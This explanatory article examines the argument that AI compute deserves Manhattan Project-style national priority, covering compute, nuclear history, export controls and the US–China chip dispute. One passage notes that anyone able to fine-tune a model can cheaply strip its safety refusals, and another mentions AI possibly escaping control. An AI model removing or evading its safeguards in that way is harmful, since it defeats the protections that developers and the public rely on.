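# AI computing power as a national security priority comparable to nuclear weapons: the argument and the case against it

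## Computing power for AI and the comparison with the atomic bomb

Since 2024, some American officials, company heads and analysts have likened the race to build advanced artificial intelligence to the race to build the atomic bomb. Their argument is about chips, data centres and electricity as much as software. They say a country with more of these physical resources than its rivals will have stronger AI, which will bring power on a scale that only nuclear weapons have brought before. They therefore want the government to treat computing power as a matter of national security and race to lead. Opponents dispute nearly every step of this argument. Some think the comparison with the bomb is wrong, or that a lead would be too brief or too hard to use. Others see the race itself as the danger, or want the electricity used to replace fossil fuels.

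### Compute, chips and data centres

"Compute" means the computing power used to make and run AI models. A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer multiplies with numbers representing the input to produce the output. Training sets the weights. To train a language model, a program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model with its weights fixed, and each answer takes a small amount of computation. A developer trains a given model once but runs inference for every user every day, so inference for a popular model can end up using more compute than training did.

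Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. They estimate about 4 × 10²⁶, roughly twenty times as many, for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two years later.

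Ordinary processors are badly suited to this work. Developers use chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once, most of them graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, which first sold such chips for video games. One of these, the H100, was the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024 and can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Berg and Ho assume that they reach 40% of their rated speed. The time that a training run needs is then

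time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × 0.4)

On these figures, training GPT-4 would have taken almost 1,700 years on a single H100, or about 100 days on 6,000 of them. Training Grok 3 in 100 days would have required about 116,000 H100s.

That many chips need their own building, called a data centre, with fast links between the machines, a cooling system and a heavy-duty power supply. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, and Berg and Ho add a tenth for cooling and other overheads, so the 116,000 chips in the example would draw about 160 megawatts. The largest projects are measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts of power, and drawing it for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. New York City uses about 50 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 5.7 gigawatts. People in the industry now often give the size of a data centre in gigawatts without mentioning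 the number of chips.

Electricity has become part of the security argument largely because new power plants are slow to build. xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in just over four months. Going by past projects, a power plant of more than three gigawatts takes about five years.

The main reason to want so much compute is that models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, provided that model size and the amount of training text grew along with it. Each tenfold increase in compute thus cut the error by about a tenth. Small, regular improvements in predicting text have accompanied large improvements in what models can do, such as writing working programs. This pattern is empirical, and no theory guarantees that it will continue.

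Since September 2024, developers have also improved models' abilities by using more compute at the inference stage. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, and each step requires more computation. Epoch AI tracks progress with an index that combines many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without that feature. Neither rate isolates the effect of compute, since developers were also improving their methods and data over the same period. A larger budget does not lead directly to a larger model, because big runs need trial runs first. Berg and Ho note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort to train than people had expected.

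Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Neither term has an agreed test, so two people who predict AGI by the same date may be predicting different things.

As of December 2026, American firms lead in AI, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes China's developers as a rotating cast of dozens. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the strongest of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed American models on 3 December. Other measures give a longer lag. An earlier count by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

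### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first atomic bombs, the other half of the comparison, began with the fear that Germany would build one first. In December 1938 scientists in Berlin discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This releases energy and more neutrons, which may split further nuclei. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of "extremely powerful bombs" and of German research. Roosevelt approved work on uranium that October. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), he believed that the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one to have such a weapon.

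The full programme ran from 1942 to 1946. Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, and final approval in December 1942. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work under General Leslie Groves. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the start, but the Allies feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission in 1944 dispelled the worry.

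Getting the material was the hardest part of building a bomb, which needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, they used three methods together, the largest of which pumped uranium in gas form through a long series of fine barriers. Plutonium had to be made, so reactors at Hanford, Washington, bombarded uranium with neutrons, and chemical plants extracted the plutonium that formed. As the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains, both routes relied on expensive and unproven processes, so the government paid for both. Scientists at a third site, Los Alamos in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

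The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine (2009) in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of US gross domestic product. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

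The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that Oak Ridge took 63% of the project's spending through the end of 1945, Hanford 21% and Los Alamos 4%. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research. He explains the German failure in the same way, since German physicists understood much of the science but their country never came close to building the factories. He also cites records found by the physicist Cameron Reed, which suggest that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the American electricity supply, not a seventh as some accounts claim.

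The plutonium bomb was so intricate that its designers wanted to test it first. They set one off in the New Mexico desert at 5:30 in the morning on 16 July 1945, in the test that Oppenheimer had named Trinity. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the official estimate of its force was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and was raised to 21 in 1963. The latest analysis, *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021), puts it at 24.8, give or take 2.

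On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb of an untested type on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 14 August. By the end of the year the bombs had killed more than 200,000 people. A June meeting with the project's industrial contractors had convinced government advisers that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in the plants needed to make such bombs. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after Trinity.

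### How the comparison reached government

People who write about AI had long and often compared it to the atomic bomb. On 19 November 2024, the comparison became part of a formal proposal to Congress. The first of ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. Its recommendations are not binding, but its twelve members approved the report unanimously.

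The Commission recommended that the government have the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items that AI depends on. DX is the top grade in the system that determines which orders a supplier must fill first. This measure has a direct precedent in the Manhattan Project, which used its own priority rating, AAA, to move its orders to the front.

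The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part is the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so it is not entirely clear which of the two Congress was being asked to pursue. The argument for racing was that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. In 1939 the Americans feared that they were behind, whereas the Commission found the United States ahead in total compute, in AI models and, together with its allies, in advanced chips, with China working hard to catch up.

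Three months later, on 28 February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the comparison at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of a wartime uranium site. The laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that he called for a "Manhattan Project 2". He was speaking near Frontier, the first computer to exceed a quintillion calculations a second. According to WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station, he added that it was critical for the United States to win this race, as it had been with "Manhattan Project 1". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also attended, and more than a thousand government scientists tried out AI models on research problems that day.

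Wright tied the AI race to energy from the start. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he said the country would win the race but must first "unleash our energy dominance". At the same event, according to WUOT's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025), he denied that there was a climate crisis and said Americans should not be afraid of using energy to win what he called the "AI arms race".

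The phrase caught on. Wright repeated it in mid-2025, and that November President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, also invoked the Manhattan Project. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Army major general Jake Kwon and CSIS's Benjamin Jensen argued that soldiers, who had built and guarded the secret cities of the 1940s, could now help build and guard data centres. By September 2026 Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, found the nuclear comparison everywhere in government rhetoric. Writers had by then also compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at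 least fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison had become the dominant one. Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy.

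## What the comparison claims and where it is inexact

Supporters of a race for AI seldom set out their whole argument in one place. The Commission's report supplies some of it, and Wright's speeches supply more. Put together from such statements, it has five premises, four of them about the world and the last about what a government should do:

1. AI ability depends on compute, which a state can count and deny to others.
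2. A large enough lead in AI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
4. A rival is racing too, and no agreement can bind it.
5. The state should therefore give compute the priority that it once gave the bomb, at the expense of other ends.

### What would have to be true

Compute matters to the argument because it is physical. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, point out that a nuclear explosion and a large language model both require a finite physical input. Few actors have enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, or enough advanced chips for a large language model. But premise 1 requires more than scarcity. Extra compute must keep producing better models, and a country short of chips must have no easy way around the shortage, such as using more efficient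 methods, stealing a finished model, or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The American government must also be able to find out roughly how many chips a rival has, and to stop it from buying or making many more. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's compute, so China, the country Washington most wants to deny compute, is already one of the two large holders.

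A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or coerce every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Premise 2 is demanding because Russia and China can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so better drones or quicker planning would not be enough. Introducing an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Rodriguez writes that some theorists think AI might find and destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks through which leaders command them, or improve missile defences. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise writes that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without devastating retaliation, which none has been able to do for decades. At least one of these routes has to work, and both sides have to believe that it works,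 since a threat coerces only a rival who takes it seriously. The definition also doesn't specify how large the lead must be.

A lead here means the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current ability. To be useful, it has to be longer than the time the leader needs to adapt a model, test it, get armed forces to adopt it and act. In Epoch AI's earlier count, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. A lead of that length might be plenty for a cyberattack that a model could carry out largely by itself, but far too short for a missile defence that takes years to build. So premises 2 and 3 have to be true of the same military use. Premise 3 would be easier to satisfy if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader pulled further ahead every month.

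Premise 4 combines a claim about what China is doing with a claim about what treaties can do. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that China strongly favours international arms control on AI because it is behind in several critical areas and intends to cheat while American companies obey the rules. Even if the paper is right about China's motives, the premise also requires that the United States could not detect the cheating or could not respond in time. A government that wants a treaty because it is behind is not necessarily racing for superintelligence, so the claim that China is racing needs separate evidence.

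Basing a policy on these four claims also requires a judgement about value. A priority rating like the bomb's would send chips, electrical equipment, power and public money to data centres before other users, including those who want the electricity to replace fossil fuels. Supporters have to show that the security gained is worth more than the best other use of these resources. They also have to show that a government priority would add something to what companies are building anyway, and that racing would be less dangerous than coming second.

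The argument needs all four factual claims to be true, and someone can be confident in each one while having reason to doubt that they all are. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This doesn't defeat the argument, since governments reasonably guard against dangers much less likely than that. But the drawbacks of the precautions matter, and a supporter who is sure of all four claims will accept much greater drawbacks than one who finds each claim merely probable.

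### Five meanings of "like nuclear weapons"

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons can mean that it calls for a similar scale of effort, has similar strategic weight, depends on a similarly scarce input, is as dangerous, or sets off a similar rivalry. These are separate claims, though one slogan may combine several of them. For example, the US Energy Department wrote in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." The post includes the comparisons of effort and rivalry, but not those of strategic weight, scarcity or danger.

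Effort is the easiest part of the comparison to separate from the others. In its peak year the Apollo programme took about the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project had, but it did not give the United States a weapon. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy for AI and prefers to compare it with the Human Genome Project, another large programme that produced no weapon.

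A technology can have strategic weight without a crash programme. A paper on international security from OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let ships work out their longitude. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, but it also changed naval warfare and soon exposed nations that had been safe from European navies. Steamships and quinine similarly extended the reach of European armies. The paper suggests that the closest parallel for AI may be the first years of the Cold War, when a range of powerful new technologies changed how states thought about their security. On that view, AI could matter as much as the bomb did without resembling it in any other respect.

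The scarcity of an input is weak evidence of how dangerous the product is. Washington could deny China advanced chips just as effectively if AI were useful only for designing cars. A threat can also be serious without a scarce input. A pandemic can kill millions with no crash programme, rare material or rival behind it, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics as well as nuclear war.

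People who agree that AI is dangerous may still have different parts of nuclear history in mind. *Today's AI Threat*, a summary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that nuclear winter is a better model for AI than the sudden destruction of a nuclear strike, because the disruption from AI would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways, as disinformation and polarisation already do. In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, Adam Tooze (2026) writes that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation. Danger on the scale that people in Silicon Valley now discuss entered the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, so anyone who cites both the Manhattan Project and the risk of extinction is combining two different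 periods.

One side can mostly imagine a rivalry, as the Americans did when they raced a German bomb programme that was making almost no progress. Rivalry can also continue long after the first weapon is built. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the Manhattan Project, the brief American nuclear monopoly and the theory of Cold War deterrence as places where people look for lessons about superintelligence. The monopoly is relevant to whether a country can make use of a lead, and deterrence theory is relevant to what happens after that lead is gone.

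The argument for racing is that AI is strategically important, depends on a scarce input and is the subject of rivalry between states, so it deserves an effort on the scale of that put into nuclear weapons. The argument does not depend on AI being catastrophically dangerous, and such danger can even be a reason not to race. A government that sees AI only as a powerful tool has little reason to go slowly. One that thinks AI might escape control has a reason to slow down whether or not it is ahead, unless it believes a rival would be even more careless. An official who cites warnings about extinction to support a faster programme therefore has to assume that a rival would be more careless, and the comparison with nuclear weapons does not establish this.

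### How scholars have used the comparison

Academic writers have mostly used nuclear history for a different purpose, to draw lessons for AI governance. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that try to do this. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "Atoms for Peace". She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and she found more through their reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

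This is a good way to learn how people use the analogy but a weaker test of whether it is sound, because a scholar who thought it worthless would have had little reason to write a paper that qualified for inclusion.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One group studies the early years of a transformative technology, especially the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test in 1945, when scientists knew a bomb was possible and some tried to control or prevent it. These writers disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust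 that cooperation requires.

A second group deals with international security and strategy. Hatz reports that its members tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy, but they accept that military AI could produce one. Klyman and Piliero list arms races among the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. The two positions differ less if the arms race is only in military uses, but officials who speak of an "AI arms race" rarely specify this.

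The third area is international institutions and agreements, including many proposals for an AI version of the nuclear inspection agency. The last is domestic safety regulation, modeled on rules for nuclear power plants rather than the bomb. Some proposals would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. Others draw on nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps its liability and requires it to carry insurance. Hatz finds this area the most optimistic part of the literature. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also put domestic rules first, arguing that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

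Most of the 43 works look to the nuclear past for ways to control a technology, though some of the works on strategy want to preserve American leadership. The Commission, by contrast, looked to that past for a way to develop the technology first. Researchers have added to this literature since Hatz's review. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in November 1945, also looks for lessons from the nuclear age.

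### The main differences

Critics most often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats this as the main reason why a policy built on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those two activities. The United States relies on this separation in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which get reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. AI's civilian and military uses can't be separated this way, because the same ability that helps chemists design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve toxin.

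Generality also changes what it means to be ahead. A few working bombs give a state a capability that a state with none lacks, but beyond some number, extra bombs add little. Klyman and Piliero write that the advantages of AI do not level off in this way. If they are right, no single achievement would complete a Manhattan Project for AI, and a country might have to keep spending for as long as it wanted to stay ahead.

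Another difference is that a model is software. Smuggling a bomb programme means moving reactors, centrifuges, fuel and scientists across borders, and other governments have a fair chance of noticing. Klyman and Piliero say that very little can stop a model's weights from spreading once a developer has published them. They accept that governments can control the chips but think governments can do little about the finished model. The phrase "digital and hard to detect", which appears in many lists of differences, therefore describes the model much better than the data centre that trained it. The spread of models is a problem for premise 1 if rivals can copy what they cannot build, and for premise 3 if copying is quick.

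Private companies own most of the technology. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. Tooze thinks political economy is the real difference between the present and the 1940s. He writes that the Manhattan Project was the model of state industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising, and Wall Street now pays for much of it. Private ownership would also complicate any state programme.

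An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere on Earth. Gibbons argues that the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold comparable power, because each can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Missiles could kill multitudes in half an hour, while a released model does damage later, when people use it maliciously. She finds the analogy helpful insofar as it shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

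To show where the comparison is inexact, Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which two experts write that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Governments guard their warheads, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their products. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back.

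Gibbons says writers have also paid too little attention to two other parts of the comparison, safety and the Manhattan Project framing. Klyman and Piliero illustrate the safety problem with permissive action links, cryptographic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, which they say the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new data) can remove those guardrails cheaply. Gibbons concludes from launch authority, safety and the Manhattan Project framing that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would give it less of both.

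Finally, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. After August 1945 it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, and several works in Hatz's review connect early efforts at nuclear control to that shared knowledge. AI has not caused a comparable catastrophe. Klyman and Piliero, who see nuclear governance as a response to the bombings, hope that policymakers will act on AI without one.

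Not all of these differences weaken the case for racing. If governments cannot agree on what the danger is, they will find it harder to agree on limits, which supports premise 4. A technology useful in every industry might also deserve a higher priority than a weapon nobody has used since 1945. But AI's generality undermines the idea of a single project with an end date, and the ease of copying software undermines the idea that the first country to succeed can keep the result to itself.

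### Whether an inexact analogy can still be useful

Hatz lists most of these objections herself, but she argues that they apply to only one use of an analogy, which is copying a policy from one field to another. That use requires the fields to be closely alike. The works she reviewed use the nuclear past in other ways, for which a modest likeness is enough.

Analysts borrow concepts from the Cold War to describe the competition over AI, including deterrence and the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another and provoke a response. These concepts also help describe how the competition differs from the Cold War. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the security dilemma with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the rewards of being first. Their model showed that investment in safety can raise overall risk if it encourages developers to release less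 mature systems sooner.

Scholars also draw warnings from the nuclear comparison, some of which depend on a difference between the two technologies. If inspections worked for uranium because it is physical, they may work less well for software. Nuclear history also makes large proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people, including Niels Bohr, proposed handing atomic energy to an international body. They failed, but advocates of shared control of compute can point out that governments once considered something just as drastic.

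Hatz is persuasive about scholarship, and she concedes that a single historical case cannot prove much. Her defence is less useful to the officials who want a second Manhattan Project. They want to go beyond borrowing a concept or a warning and have the government do for compute roughly what it did for the bomb, with the same kind of priority and for the same kind of reason. Hatz herself holds that such a direct transfer of policy requires the two cases to be closely alike. Gibbons and the *Bulletin* article can therefore be right about the policy even if Hatz is right about the research. Supporters of the race could also drop the analogy and defend the five premises on present evidence. A list of differences between AI and the bomb would then not be enough to refute them.

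## Whether AI chips resemble enriched uranium

According to Premise 1, AI ability depends on compute, which a state can count and deny to others. States already do this with enriched uranium, so people who want to keep AI chips out of China often compare the chips to it. The comparison became the subject of a public quarrel in 2026, after the United States began letting Nvidia sell a powerful chip to Chinese companies.

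### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, his April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia sends a design file to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the processors and joins them to memory from other firms, and that assembly companies in Taiwan then build them into racks.

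TSMC builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the surface. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip and get more operations out of each watt. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC's newest are 3 and 2 nanometres. Export controls prevent SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, from getting EUV machines, and Patel describes it as stuck at 7 nanometres.

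An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, to cut the time the processor spends waiting for data. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory close together on a shared base, a step called packaging. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they end up.

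The chain therefore has several points with only one or a few suppliers. Most of these suppliers are outside the United States, but Washington's foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. Washington depends on allied governments to control exports of chipmaking machines, and some senators want a law to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

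Up to this point the comparison with uranium holds. Uranium ore and silicon are both common, and the difficulty lies in processing them. The chip corresponds to the enriched uranium and the lithography machine to the enrichment plant. Withholding an EUV machine does more than withholding a chip, because it deprives a rival of every chip the machine would have made. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the chain lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see enough demand. But he was talking about firms that already know how to make the part, and China would first have to develop its own EUV machine.

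### Where chips and uranium differ

A bomb needs a minimum mass of material, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece to keep the chain reaction going. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a state could make one bomb from roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A state with a tenth of that amount could not make a bomb. Compute has no such minimum. Under the relationship between compute and prediction error that OpenAI researchers found in 2020, a developer with one-seventh of a rival's compute would train a model with an error about 10% higher (7^0.05 ≈ 1.10). The model might be much worse at some tasks, but it would work.

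A government can still set a legal threshold, as the United States did in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s, which would need more than two years to train GPT-4. The threshold marks no physical change, and a company with 700 H100s can do almost everything that a company with 750 can.

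An inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring its enrichment, which is typically 3–5% for reactor fuel and about 90% for bombs. No such test works for chips, because the same kind of chip may train a model for weapons research or pick videos for a social network. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those of online shops, so officials have to find out what a customer does with its chips. Huang told Patel that the case against selling AI chips would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory and electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory.

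Large data centres are easy to find. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate that the computers in four buildings had 286 megawatts of power available. Coloured "ghosts" in one image showed that some fans were turning. They inferred from Huawei's sales which chips the working buildings held, and estimated that these chips had the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). An outsider can therefore tell a large site from a small one, but cannot count the chips to within 10%. Chips outside large data centres are much harder to trace. An article in City Journal proposes that chips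 verify their own location.

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a state can stockpile it indefinitely. Chips fail after some years of heavy use, and competition makes them obsolete sooner. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that stopped adding chips would lose nine-tenths of its share of world compute in two years. Chips that slip past controls therefore do less lasting damage than lost bomb material would, but a government that wants to hold a rival back has to maintain the controls year after year.

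The biggest practical difference is that the best AI chips are easier to do without. The main alternative to enriched uranium is plutonium, which also requires large, conspicuous plants. A developer short of the best chips can use more efficient methods, distillation, or a larger number of worse chips and more electricity. It can also rent chips abroad. A company in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia, while a bomb maker needs physical possession of the uranium.

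### The quarrel over the H200

The H200, like the H100, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but it has more memory. By 2026 Nvidia's American customers were buying a newer generation, Blackwell, and waiting for another, Vera Rubin. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the government began to consider applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. The arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

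Dario Amodei made his remark about nuclear weapons and North Korea that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He also called selling the chips to China a big mistake with "incredible national security implications", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he thought the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. If so, selling them would give away an advantage that China could not soon match on its own. His company takes the same position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argues that the democracies mostly need to avoid squandering their lead.

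Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they are short of chips. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so Amodei was criticising one of his backers. Patel said he was playing devil's advocate and did not know whether selling the chips was a good idea. Crusoe, a cloud company that runs on Nvidia chips, was one of his episode's sponsors.

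Patel put to Huang a version of Amodei's remark in which Boeing boasts that it made the casings for the missiles sold to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then compared AI chips to enriched uranium, which the United States does not send to other countries even though it has good uses as well as bad ones. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and later said that Nvidia sells a chip, which China can make for itself.

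Much of the argument was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be secure. Patel asked whether China might have got such a model first with more chips. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, of a kind abundant in China. He said China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers. He thought China had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about, and that the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

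Patel accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos. He thought compute would still affect when it did so and how widely it could use the model, since a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Because Anthropic trained such a model first, it could withhold the model while American companies repaired their software. He also cited the founder of DeepSeek and leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team, who have said that a lack of compute is what holds them back.

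Huang next argued that cheap energy makes up for weaker chips. AI work divides easily among many processors, so a country with plenty of power can run four or ten times as many old ones. He said that China had fully powered data centres standing empty, that its 7-nanometre chips were about as good as Hopper, and that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper. Patel objected that China would first have to be able to make that many chips. He added that its older memory moved data much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten, which matters because the flow of data often limits both training and inference. Huang said that Huawei could link more chips together. Patel replied that if China has power to spare, every imported chip adds to its compute straight away, so abundant energy is also a reason to withhold chips.

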